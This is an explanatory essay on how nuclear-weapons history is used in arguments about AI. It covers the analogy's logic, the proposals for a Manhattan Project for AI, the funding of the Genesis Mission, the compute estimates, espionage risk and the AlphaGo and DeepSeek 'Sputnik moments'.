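# The nuclear comparison in arguments about AI

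## The nuclear history behind the comparison, and how analogies argue

A nuclear comparison is an argument that draws a conclusion about artificial intelligence (AI) from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or the history of either. Politicians, company heads, scientists and campaigners have used such arguments since 2023, the year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, recounts how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race to build advanced AI "Manhattan Project 2", a reference to the wartime program that built the first atomic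 bombs. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and strategy, quotes the remark in a 2026 article.

Altman's nuclear comparison was about an overseer and Wright's was about a race, but both drew on the same period of history. Nearly everything people cite in this debate happened between 1938 and 1968.

### From fission to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

- December 1938: In Berlin the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium broke into much lighter elements when they bombarded it with neutrons. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission. A splitting nucleus also throws off neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A controlled chain reaction can supply heat and power and an unchecked one a huge explosion,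 as Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, explains.
- Early 1939: The physicist Leo Szilard campaigned in New York to keep fission research secret. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, physicists discussed withholding their results until a group in Paris published its own.
- August to October 1939: Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which he had drafted with Szilard's help. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, began with uranium as a coming source of energy. Only then did he raise "extremely powerful bombs" and the German interest in uranium. Roosevelt heard the case on October 11 and set up a committee, whose first grant to Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi came to $6,000. Late in life Einstein called signing the letter his biggest regret.
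- 1942 to 1945: The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the only atomic bomb effort of the Second World War that succeeded. Germany, the rival that had frightened Szilard, was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission in 1944.
- August 1945: The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, less than seven years after the Berlin experiment. The next year it put forward the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.
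- 1949: The first Soviet test ended the American monopoly after four years.
- 1957: Governments founded the IAEA, which President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. On October 4 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik carried no weapon, but NASA's *Historical Resources* records the public's fear that a country able to launch satellites could also launch nuclear missiles at the United States. The shock intensified the arms race, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, in *Sputnik, 1957*.
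- October 1962: The United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. For about two weeks the two powers stood closer to nuclear war than at any other time, until the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles.
- 1968: The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. The five recognized nuclear powers promise to negotiate toward disarmament, and all members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy.

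Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks the common story that the horror of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading is too simple. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the spread, and governments took more than a decade to build the first international authority. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and limit the weapons, but also to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks and to turn public attention away from its military side. An argument that compares AI to nuclear weapons can therefore go wrong because the speaker has the nuclear history wrong.

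### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, points out what a less familiar case has in common with it, and infers that the two share something more. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the other one the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form, which in plain words runs:

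1. The source and the target are alike in certain known ways.
2. The source has a further feature, Q.
3. So the target has Q as well, or something close to it.

The conclusion of an argument by analogy never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a general rule for when an analogy supports its conclusion. Counting similarities does not work, because some are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same color gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with flocking.

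An argument from analogy depends, then, on whether the shared feature bears on the inferred one. Mary Hesse, who wrote a standard account of analogy in science, required a causal link between the two features in the source case and no known difference that breaks the link in the target case. For example, fission and modern AI both depend on scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium in one case and advanced chips in the other. That might be a reason to think inspectors could police AI, since inspectors of nuclear sites work largely by accounting for material. The fact that both technologies grew out of university research is not such a reason. The two technologies need not look alike, because an analogy, as the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines it in *Analogy*, carries over a system of relations whether or not the things related resemble each other. Pointing out that software isn't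 radioactive is therefore an objection only if someone shows that the argument depends on radioactivity.

Aristotle saw that an argument from example depends on a general claim. Suppose an Athenian argues that war with Thebes would be an evil by citing the Thebans' war against Phocis, which was an evil to them. The general claim here is that fighting one's neighbors is an evil. If the speaker states it, a critic can look for wars between neighbors that turned out well, but if he leaves it out, the example seems to prove the point by itself.

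Scientists can get around this difficulty by running experiments, which governments mostly can't do. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity of the laboratory, guessed that metal points would attract both, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can try out a treaty or a crash program on AI and then go back and start over, so officials facing something new tend to argue over which past case it resembles. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson's administration debated Vietnam partly as a choice between two precedents, Munich and Korea. A Rockefeller Foundation essay uses this episode to introduce its discussion of AI metaphors.

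### Four questions, tried on Bill Gates

Four questions are enough to take a nuclear comparison apart:

1. Which nuclear episode does the speaker cite?
2. Which feature does AI supposedly share with it?
3. What conclusion does the speaker draw?
4. Which unstated premise carries the argument from the shared feature to the conclusion?

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the comparison briefly in March 2019, at the opening of Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019) reports him saying that the world had not had many technologies that were "both promising and dangerous". "We had nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and so far so good," he said.

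Gates's analogy draws on the whole nuclear age. Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that each brings great benefits and great dangers. He concludes, with guarded optimism, that people have lived with such a technology before and can do it again. This conclusion depends on a premise like "whatever has prevented a nuclear catastrophe will also be there for AI."

That premise is harder to accept than the remark was. "So far so good" leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully partly by luck, the good record since 1945 also depended partly on luck, which can't be counted on with AI. A difference between the two cases also came up at the same event. Governments developed nuclear reactors and weapons almost entirely by themselves, while universities and private companies lead AI research, and Gates remarked that "the government just doesn't see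 it in the same way". If state control helped to keep the nuclear record good, he had named a protection that AI lacked. His optimism may still be right, but to support it he would have to establish what prevented nuclear war and whether AI has an equivalent.

In a July 2023 blog post, Gates returned to the theme and compared large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to cars and nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2023). Both earlier inventions had frightened the public.

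Elon Musk had used the comparison as a warning well before either remark. On August 3, 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far exceeds human intellect, and wrote: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced the post, which readers shared and favorited thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. The four questions have different answers in his case. Musk cites no episode, only the weapon's power to destroy, and he concludes only that people should be careful. Few people dispute his premise that very dangerous things call for care. The dispute is over the likeness, that is, whether AI could be that dangerous, and mentioning nuclear weapons provides no evidence on that.

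### The bomb, the power station and the Cold War

Gates combined nuclear weapons and nuclear energy in a single comparison, as many people do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the nuclear analogy as "not monolithic". The term covers at least three comparisons, which support different policies.

Someone who compares AI with the bomb is usually pointing to its destructive power. That comparison naturally leads to policies that keep AI in very few hands, such as secrecy, state custody and nonproliferation (stopping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors). A comparison with nuclear power instead suggests a useful machine, often privately owned, that can fail badly. It leads to safety regulation, such as licenses, risk limits that operators must prove they can meet, liability insurance, and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

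The technology itself matters less in comparisons with the Cold War. The shared feature is two rival powers in a security dilemma, where each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. The comparison can equally support outbuilding the rival or striking a deal with it, and the years from Sputnik to the NPT contain precedents for both.

Suppose a company has trained a model more capable than any on the market and wants to sell access to it. Someone who compares the model to a nuclear bomb will ask why a private company has it at all. If the same person compared it to a nuclear power station, they would want to see evidence that it is safe before anyone uses it. Someone thinking like a Cold War strategist will ask how far behind the Chinese laboratories are.

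Some episodes belong to more than one kind. The Manhattan Project was both a bomb project and a race, and the IAEA exists because the same uranium can go into a reactor or a warhead. Critics sometimes object that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises were mainly disagreements about where that line lay, and that states drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. On her account, the objection is weaker than it sounds. AI has had far less time for such negotiation.

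The argument runs into trouble when a speaker changes comparison midway, using the bomb to show that AI is dangerous and then the Cold War to show that their own country must build it first. Danger alone is not a reason to build first. The argument also needs the claim that the rival will go ahead whatever anyone else does, and the history of fission provides little evidence about the rival's intentions. In 1939 Szilard and his colleagues had good reason to fear a German bomb, but Germany never came close to making one.

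### One comparison among dozens

People can compare AI to many things besides nuclear technology. In *AI is Like…*, Maas (2023) surveyed 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five themes: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (for instance, as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without understanding), how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal or a slave), what they use it for, and what side effects it has. Nuclear weapons appear under use, as an example of a "critical strategic asset", a few lines above electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine.

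Maas lists the issues that each analogy brings to a policymaker's attention. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons highlights geopolitics, races between states and global proliferation, while comparing it to electricity highlights its use across every sector, its effects on industry, and who gains and who loses. A minister who starts with one analogy may never consider issues raised by the other, such as proliferation or wages. Proposals modelled on existing institutions have the same effect. Maas observes that anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI, or a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, also tacitly compares AI with the technology or science that institution handles.

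Maas declines to rank the 55 analogies. He thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and he recommends asking which features it hides and which other analogies were available. That seems right for a label or a figure of speech, but it is too lenient when someone offers an analogy as a reason for a policy, because the argument then has a premise that can be false.

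The public also has its own metaphors for AI, which *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. In government, policy debate and the press, though, the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons "appears to have won out over the rest", according to the 2026 article in War on the Rocks.

It is hard to say how much such a victory changes what governments do. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" and then recommended a response. Readers of the beast version leaned more toward policing and punishment, while readers of the virus version gave more weight to measures resembling public health. But a majority of the virus group still chose policing and punishment, though a smaller one than in the beast group.

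## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2025, President Donald Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) called for a national effort on AI "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission and Trump's energy secretary had used the comparison before him, and they meant different things by it. A Manhattan Project for AI can mean a guarded crash program to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work), government contracts for AI companies, a campaign to build power plants, or research grants for scientists who use AI. Some people want a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

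### The original

In 1942 the US Army put one officer, General Leslie Groves, in command of its atomic bomb effort. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Groves kept the project secret from nearly all of Congress and from the vice president.

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapon, received less than 5 percent of the Manhattan Project's money. More than four-fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Private companies such as DuPont built and ran those plants under contract, so using contractors would not by itself make an AI program different from the original. But the government decided what to build, owned the plants and kept the product, which nobody could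 sell.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wider audience in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might secure such a program. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

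Aschenbrenner presents a Manhattan Project for AI mainly as a forecast, based on how the government acted slowly and then suddenly on the atomic bomb. Szilard saw the possibility of a bomb early, but officials brushed him off. When the British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was coming, the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began that December. Aschenbrenner expects the same pattern with AI. He also cites the spring of 2020, when Congress went from indifference about Covid-19 to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks.

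He also thinks the government should run the project, for reasons that have little to do with speed:

- Command: If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, no chief executive should control it. Democracies don't keep nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies have their own arsenals.
- Theft: A company can't hold off an all-out Chinese espionage campaign. Whoever steals a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, has the model itself.
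- Safety: Companies in competition will find it hard to stop and fix a problem. A single project with a clear lead could spend some of that lead on caution.
- Nonproliferation: Someone has to keep superintelligence from hostile states and terrorists, and offer other countries its peaceful benefits in return for restraint, as Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear energy.

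He proposes a weapons program, but a looser one than Groves's. The government would probably work with AI laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that includes cloud companies. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, and he admits that by this standard his plan is "unprecedentedly privatized". Unlike the Manhattan Project, his would not be kept secret from Congress, and the Senate would confirm its senior officials.

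One objection to the prediction is that many technologies with great military value never had a Manhattan Project. Armies need steel, explosives, electricity and the internet, yet governments mostly buy them like any other customer. A reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay against Aschenbrenner's forecast, replied that AI is more like the bomb than like steel, because it has a difficult step that outsiders can monitor, as the bomb did in uranium enrichment. The reader thought nationalization "fairly plausible, but not indisputable", which seems about right. A bottleneck makes a takeover possible, since the government can seize or ration whatever passes through it, but it doesn't give the government a reason to take over.

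*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a different complaint, that the forecast could be self-fulfilling, because telling officials that a national security race is inevitable makes one more likely. If the complaint is correct, Aschenbrenner's forecast is more likely to come true, but that is a reason to ask for better evidence before repeating it.

### The commission's contracts

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). This was the commission's first recommendation of the year. The commission defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain and that also surpass the sharpest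 human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher than the first and close to what others call superintelligence, so the recommendation leaves it unclear when the United States would have won the race.

The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating, AAA.

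Apart from that rating, the recommendation has little in common with the Manhattan Project, and the commission described what amounts to a large procurement program. The recommendation contains no budget, government laboratory, secrecy rules or safety provisions. In *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Axios asked the commissioner Michael Kuiken what the project would involve. He answered that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He then mentioned the space race and the Apollo program. ThePrint reported that another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, offered faster permits for data centers as an example of how government and business might work together.

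Congress is free to ignore the commission's advice. A year later, the commission put its main recommendation on competition in advanced technology in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it repeated the call. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) also includes a "Quantum First" goal for quantum computing by 2030 and a plan to let Chinese customers rent the most advanced AI chips through the cloud but not buy them.

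### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

Wright, the energy secretary, used the slogan in February 2025 while touring laboratories that his department inherited from the bomb program. He called on scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia to win "the next race: AI" (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization*, 2025). On February 28 he was at Oak Ridge for the start of a session in which more than 1,000 of the department's scientists and OpenAI employees worked together on AI. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025).

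WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, a public radio report from Tennessee, quotes Wright warning that the country "will lose Manhattan Project 2" unless it unleashes its innovators, entrepreneurs and builders. The politicians beside him talked about electricity and new nuclear reactors. This is an argument for removing obstacles to private companies, whereas in the original Manhattan Project the government directed companies toward something they would never have built for themselves.

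Trump's order of November 24, 2025 launched the Genesis Mission and made the Energy Department responsible for a computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, the world's largest collection of such data. Scientists will use the platform to train models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in areas from biotechnology to fusion, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) said that day that the mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

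The order does not mention AGI. Its opening section describes the country as in a race for technological dominance, but the program it sets up would apply AI to science. The Manhattan Project had a single goal, while this program has at least 20. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it also invites universities and companies to take part, with some controls on access. The strongest link between the two is that they involve the same laboratories.

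The order had no budget of its own either, and it came while federal agencies were cutting research grants, as Scientific American pointed out. Money followed in stages, including $320 million that the department awarded in December, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The recipients included 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories, and a consortium that is to build "self-improving AI models" for science and energy.

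On July 22, 2026 the department chose the first 278 projects from an open call. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest award, $60 million over three years, will go to a project at Idaho National Laboratory that aims to use AI to halve the time and operating cost of nuclear reactors, as Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the research funding available at $293 million, an average of about $1 million per project. Genesis may turn out to be very good for science, but that average is the size of an ordinary research grant. The sums are also provisional, because the department can still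 withdraw a selection during negotiations.

### A Manhattan Project for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had proposed a Manhattan Project with the opposite purpose a year before Aschenbrenner wrote. In a Politico article of May 2023, he called for government data centers, cut off from outside networks, where companies would train and test their riskiest models. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, his commentary on the article for the foundation, sorts research by risk. Only participating companies would have clearance for the most dangerous "red" projects, while every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to disclose research of medium to high risk.

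Hammond uses the nuclear history with some care. OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that an international agency like the IAEA enforce such tiers. Hammond answers that the IAEA goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project. Hammond concludes that the United States should build the system at home first, as long as it leads in AI. The people who had made the bomb did know best what an inspector should look for, and no comparable public expertise exists on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

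The comparison is weaker on the science. By 1942 physicists understood how a chain reaction worked, and Groves mostly had to produce enough material and make it explode at the right moment. Hammond describes the understanding of how powerful AI could go rogue as "immature at best". A crash program is good at engineering a known principle on a large scale, but less obviously good at discovering one. It would also be hard to know when a safety project had succeeded, whereas everyone at the first bomb test in July 1945 could see that it had worked. And a safety project that needs dangerous models to test starts to resemble Aschenbrenner's project, because it will have to obtain or build those models.

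*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from that overlap and considers a US government that has already brought all AGI development into one project under its control. The government might not need a new law to do this. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and can control the distribution of essential materials. By taking most of the computing power, the government could effectively ban large training runs elsewhere without nationalizing any company.

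### What a national project would add

People usually invoke the Manhattan Project to suggest a scale of spending that only a government could manage, as was true in 1942. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Berg and Ho calculate that the original project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and that NASA spent 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo.

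Private companies now spend more than either. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a surge in AI investment that some observers rank as the largest of its kind. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it related to AI, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

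| Program | In recent dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, entire cost (about $2 billion at the time) | about $35 billion | about 0.9% of one year's GDP |
| Manhattan Project, peak year (Berg and Ho) | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak year of Apollo (Berg and Ho) | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 plans (Tom's Hardware) | $725 billion | about 2.3% |
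| Genesis Mission, all federal commitments (Nuclear News) | $5 billion | under 0.02% |

The four companies plan to spend, in a single year, about twenty times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Manhattan Project. As a share of GDP, their planned spending is closer to six times the project's in its peak year. The GDP comparison is fairer for judging how much effort a country is making, because the American economy was far smaller in the 1940s. By either measure, private AI development no longer lacks money.

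Berg and Ho also estimated how large a model a national project could train. They measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Their first method assumed that the government would spend at Apollo's rate, $244 billion a year, for three years, with a fifth of the money going to costs other than hardware. It also assumed that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year and that the chips would run for 100 days at 40 percent of their capacity. The result was about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second method, which extended the trend in sales of Nvidia's AI chips and pooled all the American ones, gave 27 million chips (counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100) and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest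 model known when they wrote.

They think the electricity supply would not stop the project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but the gas-fired plants already due to open in 2027 would supply 8.8 gigawatts, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority.

Berg and Ho describe their analysis as an exploration of what is possible, and they do not predict or recommend a national project. They name several possible obstacles. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, and these take time whatever the budget. A government that tried to buy every chip in the country would drive up the price. The end-of-2027 date is also doubtful now, because the calculation assumed three years of spending. A project that began in late 2026 could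 reach that size by then only if it took over chips that companies had already bought.

A government could still contribute mainly by pooling those chips. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. That would matter to someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead of months could be decisive. But it would come from merging competitors, which neither the commission nor Trump's order proposed.

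### The rival that wasn't there

Germany never came close to building the bomb that Szilard had feared, and by 1942 it had stopped trying. Its officials judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and left their physicists with a modest reactor program. The Americans still spent the next two years racing to build one before Germany.

At Oak Ridge, Wright presented China as the rival that Germany had been during the original Manhattan Project. "China has huge resources," he told his audience, and it was "massively focused on artificial intelligence". Advocates can defend the parallel on two grounds. First, the decision of 1941 was right given what anyone knew then. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had excellent physicists, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. A government that waited for proof in such a case might act too late. Second,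 nobody has to guess whether China has a serious AI industry, because its companies publish capable models that anyone can download.

The first answer is good, but it justifies less than the people who give it want. It supports starting a project under uncertainty, together with a large effort to find out what the rival is doing. The Allies had spent most of the money by the time they learned the truth about Germany's bomb program. On the second answer, a strong commercial industry is not the same as a state program to reach AGI first, and the commission's recommendation cites no such program. In its 2025 recommendation on quantum computing, where it lacked evidence, the commission openly "presumes that China is actively racing" to build machines that can break codes and is probably hiding its best work, much as American physicists presumed about Germany.

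The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and in August the United States used the weapon on Japan, which had never come close to building one. The war with Japan was still going on, and many people at the time thought the bomb would save lives by ending it. Even so, the reason many of the scientists had joined the project was gone, and the work sped up. If Congress founded an AGI project on the claim that China was racing, it would need to decide in advance what should happen if China turned out not to be. The commission's recommendation contains no condition for stopping the project.

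### The spies who got in

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project, but the Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for that argument. Groves used fences, background checks, mail censorship and a rule that workers should know only what their own job required. These measures kept the secret from Germany, Japan and the American public, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed information out of Los Alamos, and Soviet intelligence knew about the project before anyone briefed Harry Truman, who was vice president until April 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Historians commonly estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

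Advocates reply that the alternative is worse. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Outsiders can't check this, but few people would expect a startup to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. *Situational Awareness* lists what that would take: extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centers. A government could impose these measures more easily than a company could. But *America's Superintelligence Project*, which followed a year of work on how to secure a national project, also warns that doing so "wouldn't be easy".

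Theft would also do more damage to an AI project than it did to the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had the stolen bomb design but still needed four years after Hiroshima to build its own bomb, because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A stolen model needs only chips to run on, and China already has some. A national project would put the country's best work in one place, which would make it easier to guard but could also let a single spy take all of it.

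Aschenbrenner makes the problem harder because he wants to bring in Britain and other allies under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the secret pact by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb. Fuchs came to the United States that December with the British scientists admitted under the agreement, and the Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk.

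## AI events described as a Sputnik moment

The Manhattan Project grew in secret, but a national program in peacetime needs the support of voters and legislators. People who want such a program for AI therefore look for a "Sputnik moment", a public shock that convinces a country it has fallen behind a rival in an important technology. Commentators have applied the phrase mainly to two events. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go, which supposedly convinced China that it was behind in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, which supposedly had the same effect on the United States.

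### What the satellite showed

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except transmit radio signals. The public's fear of nuclear missiles came from the rocket the Soviet Union used to launch the satellite, a modified R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). According to a NASA chronology, the R-7 had first flown successfully only six weeks earlier.

President Eisenhower tried to calm people down, telling reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. According to NASA's history of its origins, his administration privately saw an advantage. Sputnik had crossed many borders without drawing a diplomatic protest, which set a useful precedent for American spy satellites. But Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate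 majority leader, started planning an investigation on the night of the launch. He saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his party and his career.

The United States put its first satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on January 31, 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. The government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in February. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September to train more scientists and engineers, and NASA opened on October 1. The education act owed its name to Stewart McClure, a committee clerk who, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, suggested promoting an education bill as a defense measure to improve its chances of passing.

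### The missile gap

Americans correctly inferred from Sputnik that the Soviet Union could build a long-range missile, but many also wrongly inferred that it was building hundreds. In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, while Air Force intelligence expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960. It never had more ICBMs in place than the United States during these years.

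American analysts had earlier predicted 500 Soviet bombers, partly because the Soviets repeatedly flew the same planes past spectators at a 1955 air show. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories couldn't be building so many. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says analysts then decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500.

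The mistaken belief in a missile gap persisted for several reasons. Early estimates covered what Soviet factories could produce, and people compared them with what the United States planned to produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", although he had chosen to wait for a better design. The Air Force stood to gain bigger budgets if people believed the Soviet force was large, and the Democrats stood to gain votes. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, even after the CIA's director briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that the briefing did not settle the question, because spy planes had not photographed the whole Soviet Union. Eisenhower had photographs that undercut the claim, but he could not publish them without revealing how he got them.

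The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". A president without good intelligence could hardly tell the public that Khrushchev was bluffing. Satellite photographs slowly ended the argument. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) reproduces the September 1961 assessment, in which the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. Kaplan and Day both put the true number at four.

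Sputnik is therefore a mixed precedent. Within a year of the launch, the United States had created institutions that it still values. It had also sped up its weapons programs to counter a missile force that did not exist, and talk of a treaty to ban nuclear tests faded for several years, according to the Office of the Historian.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

According to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Sputnik moved Americans to act because it showed that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. By that standard, AlphaGo was plausibly a Sputnik moment for China. A Western company had used a technology in which China trailed to beat champions of Go, a Chinese game more than 2,500 years old.

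Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, gave the best-known account of AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. *Excerpt*, a passage from the book, reports that more than 280 million Chinese viewers followed the March 2016 match in which the Go program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 AlphaGo defeated China's Ke Jie, the top player in the world. The authorities blocked live coverage of that match, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Less than two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

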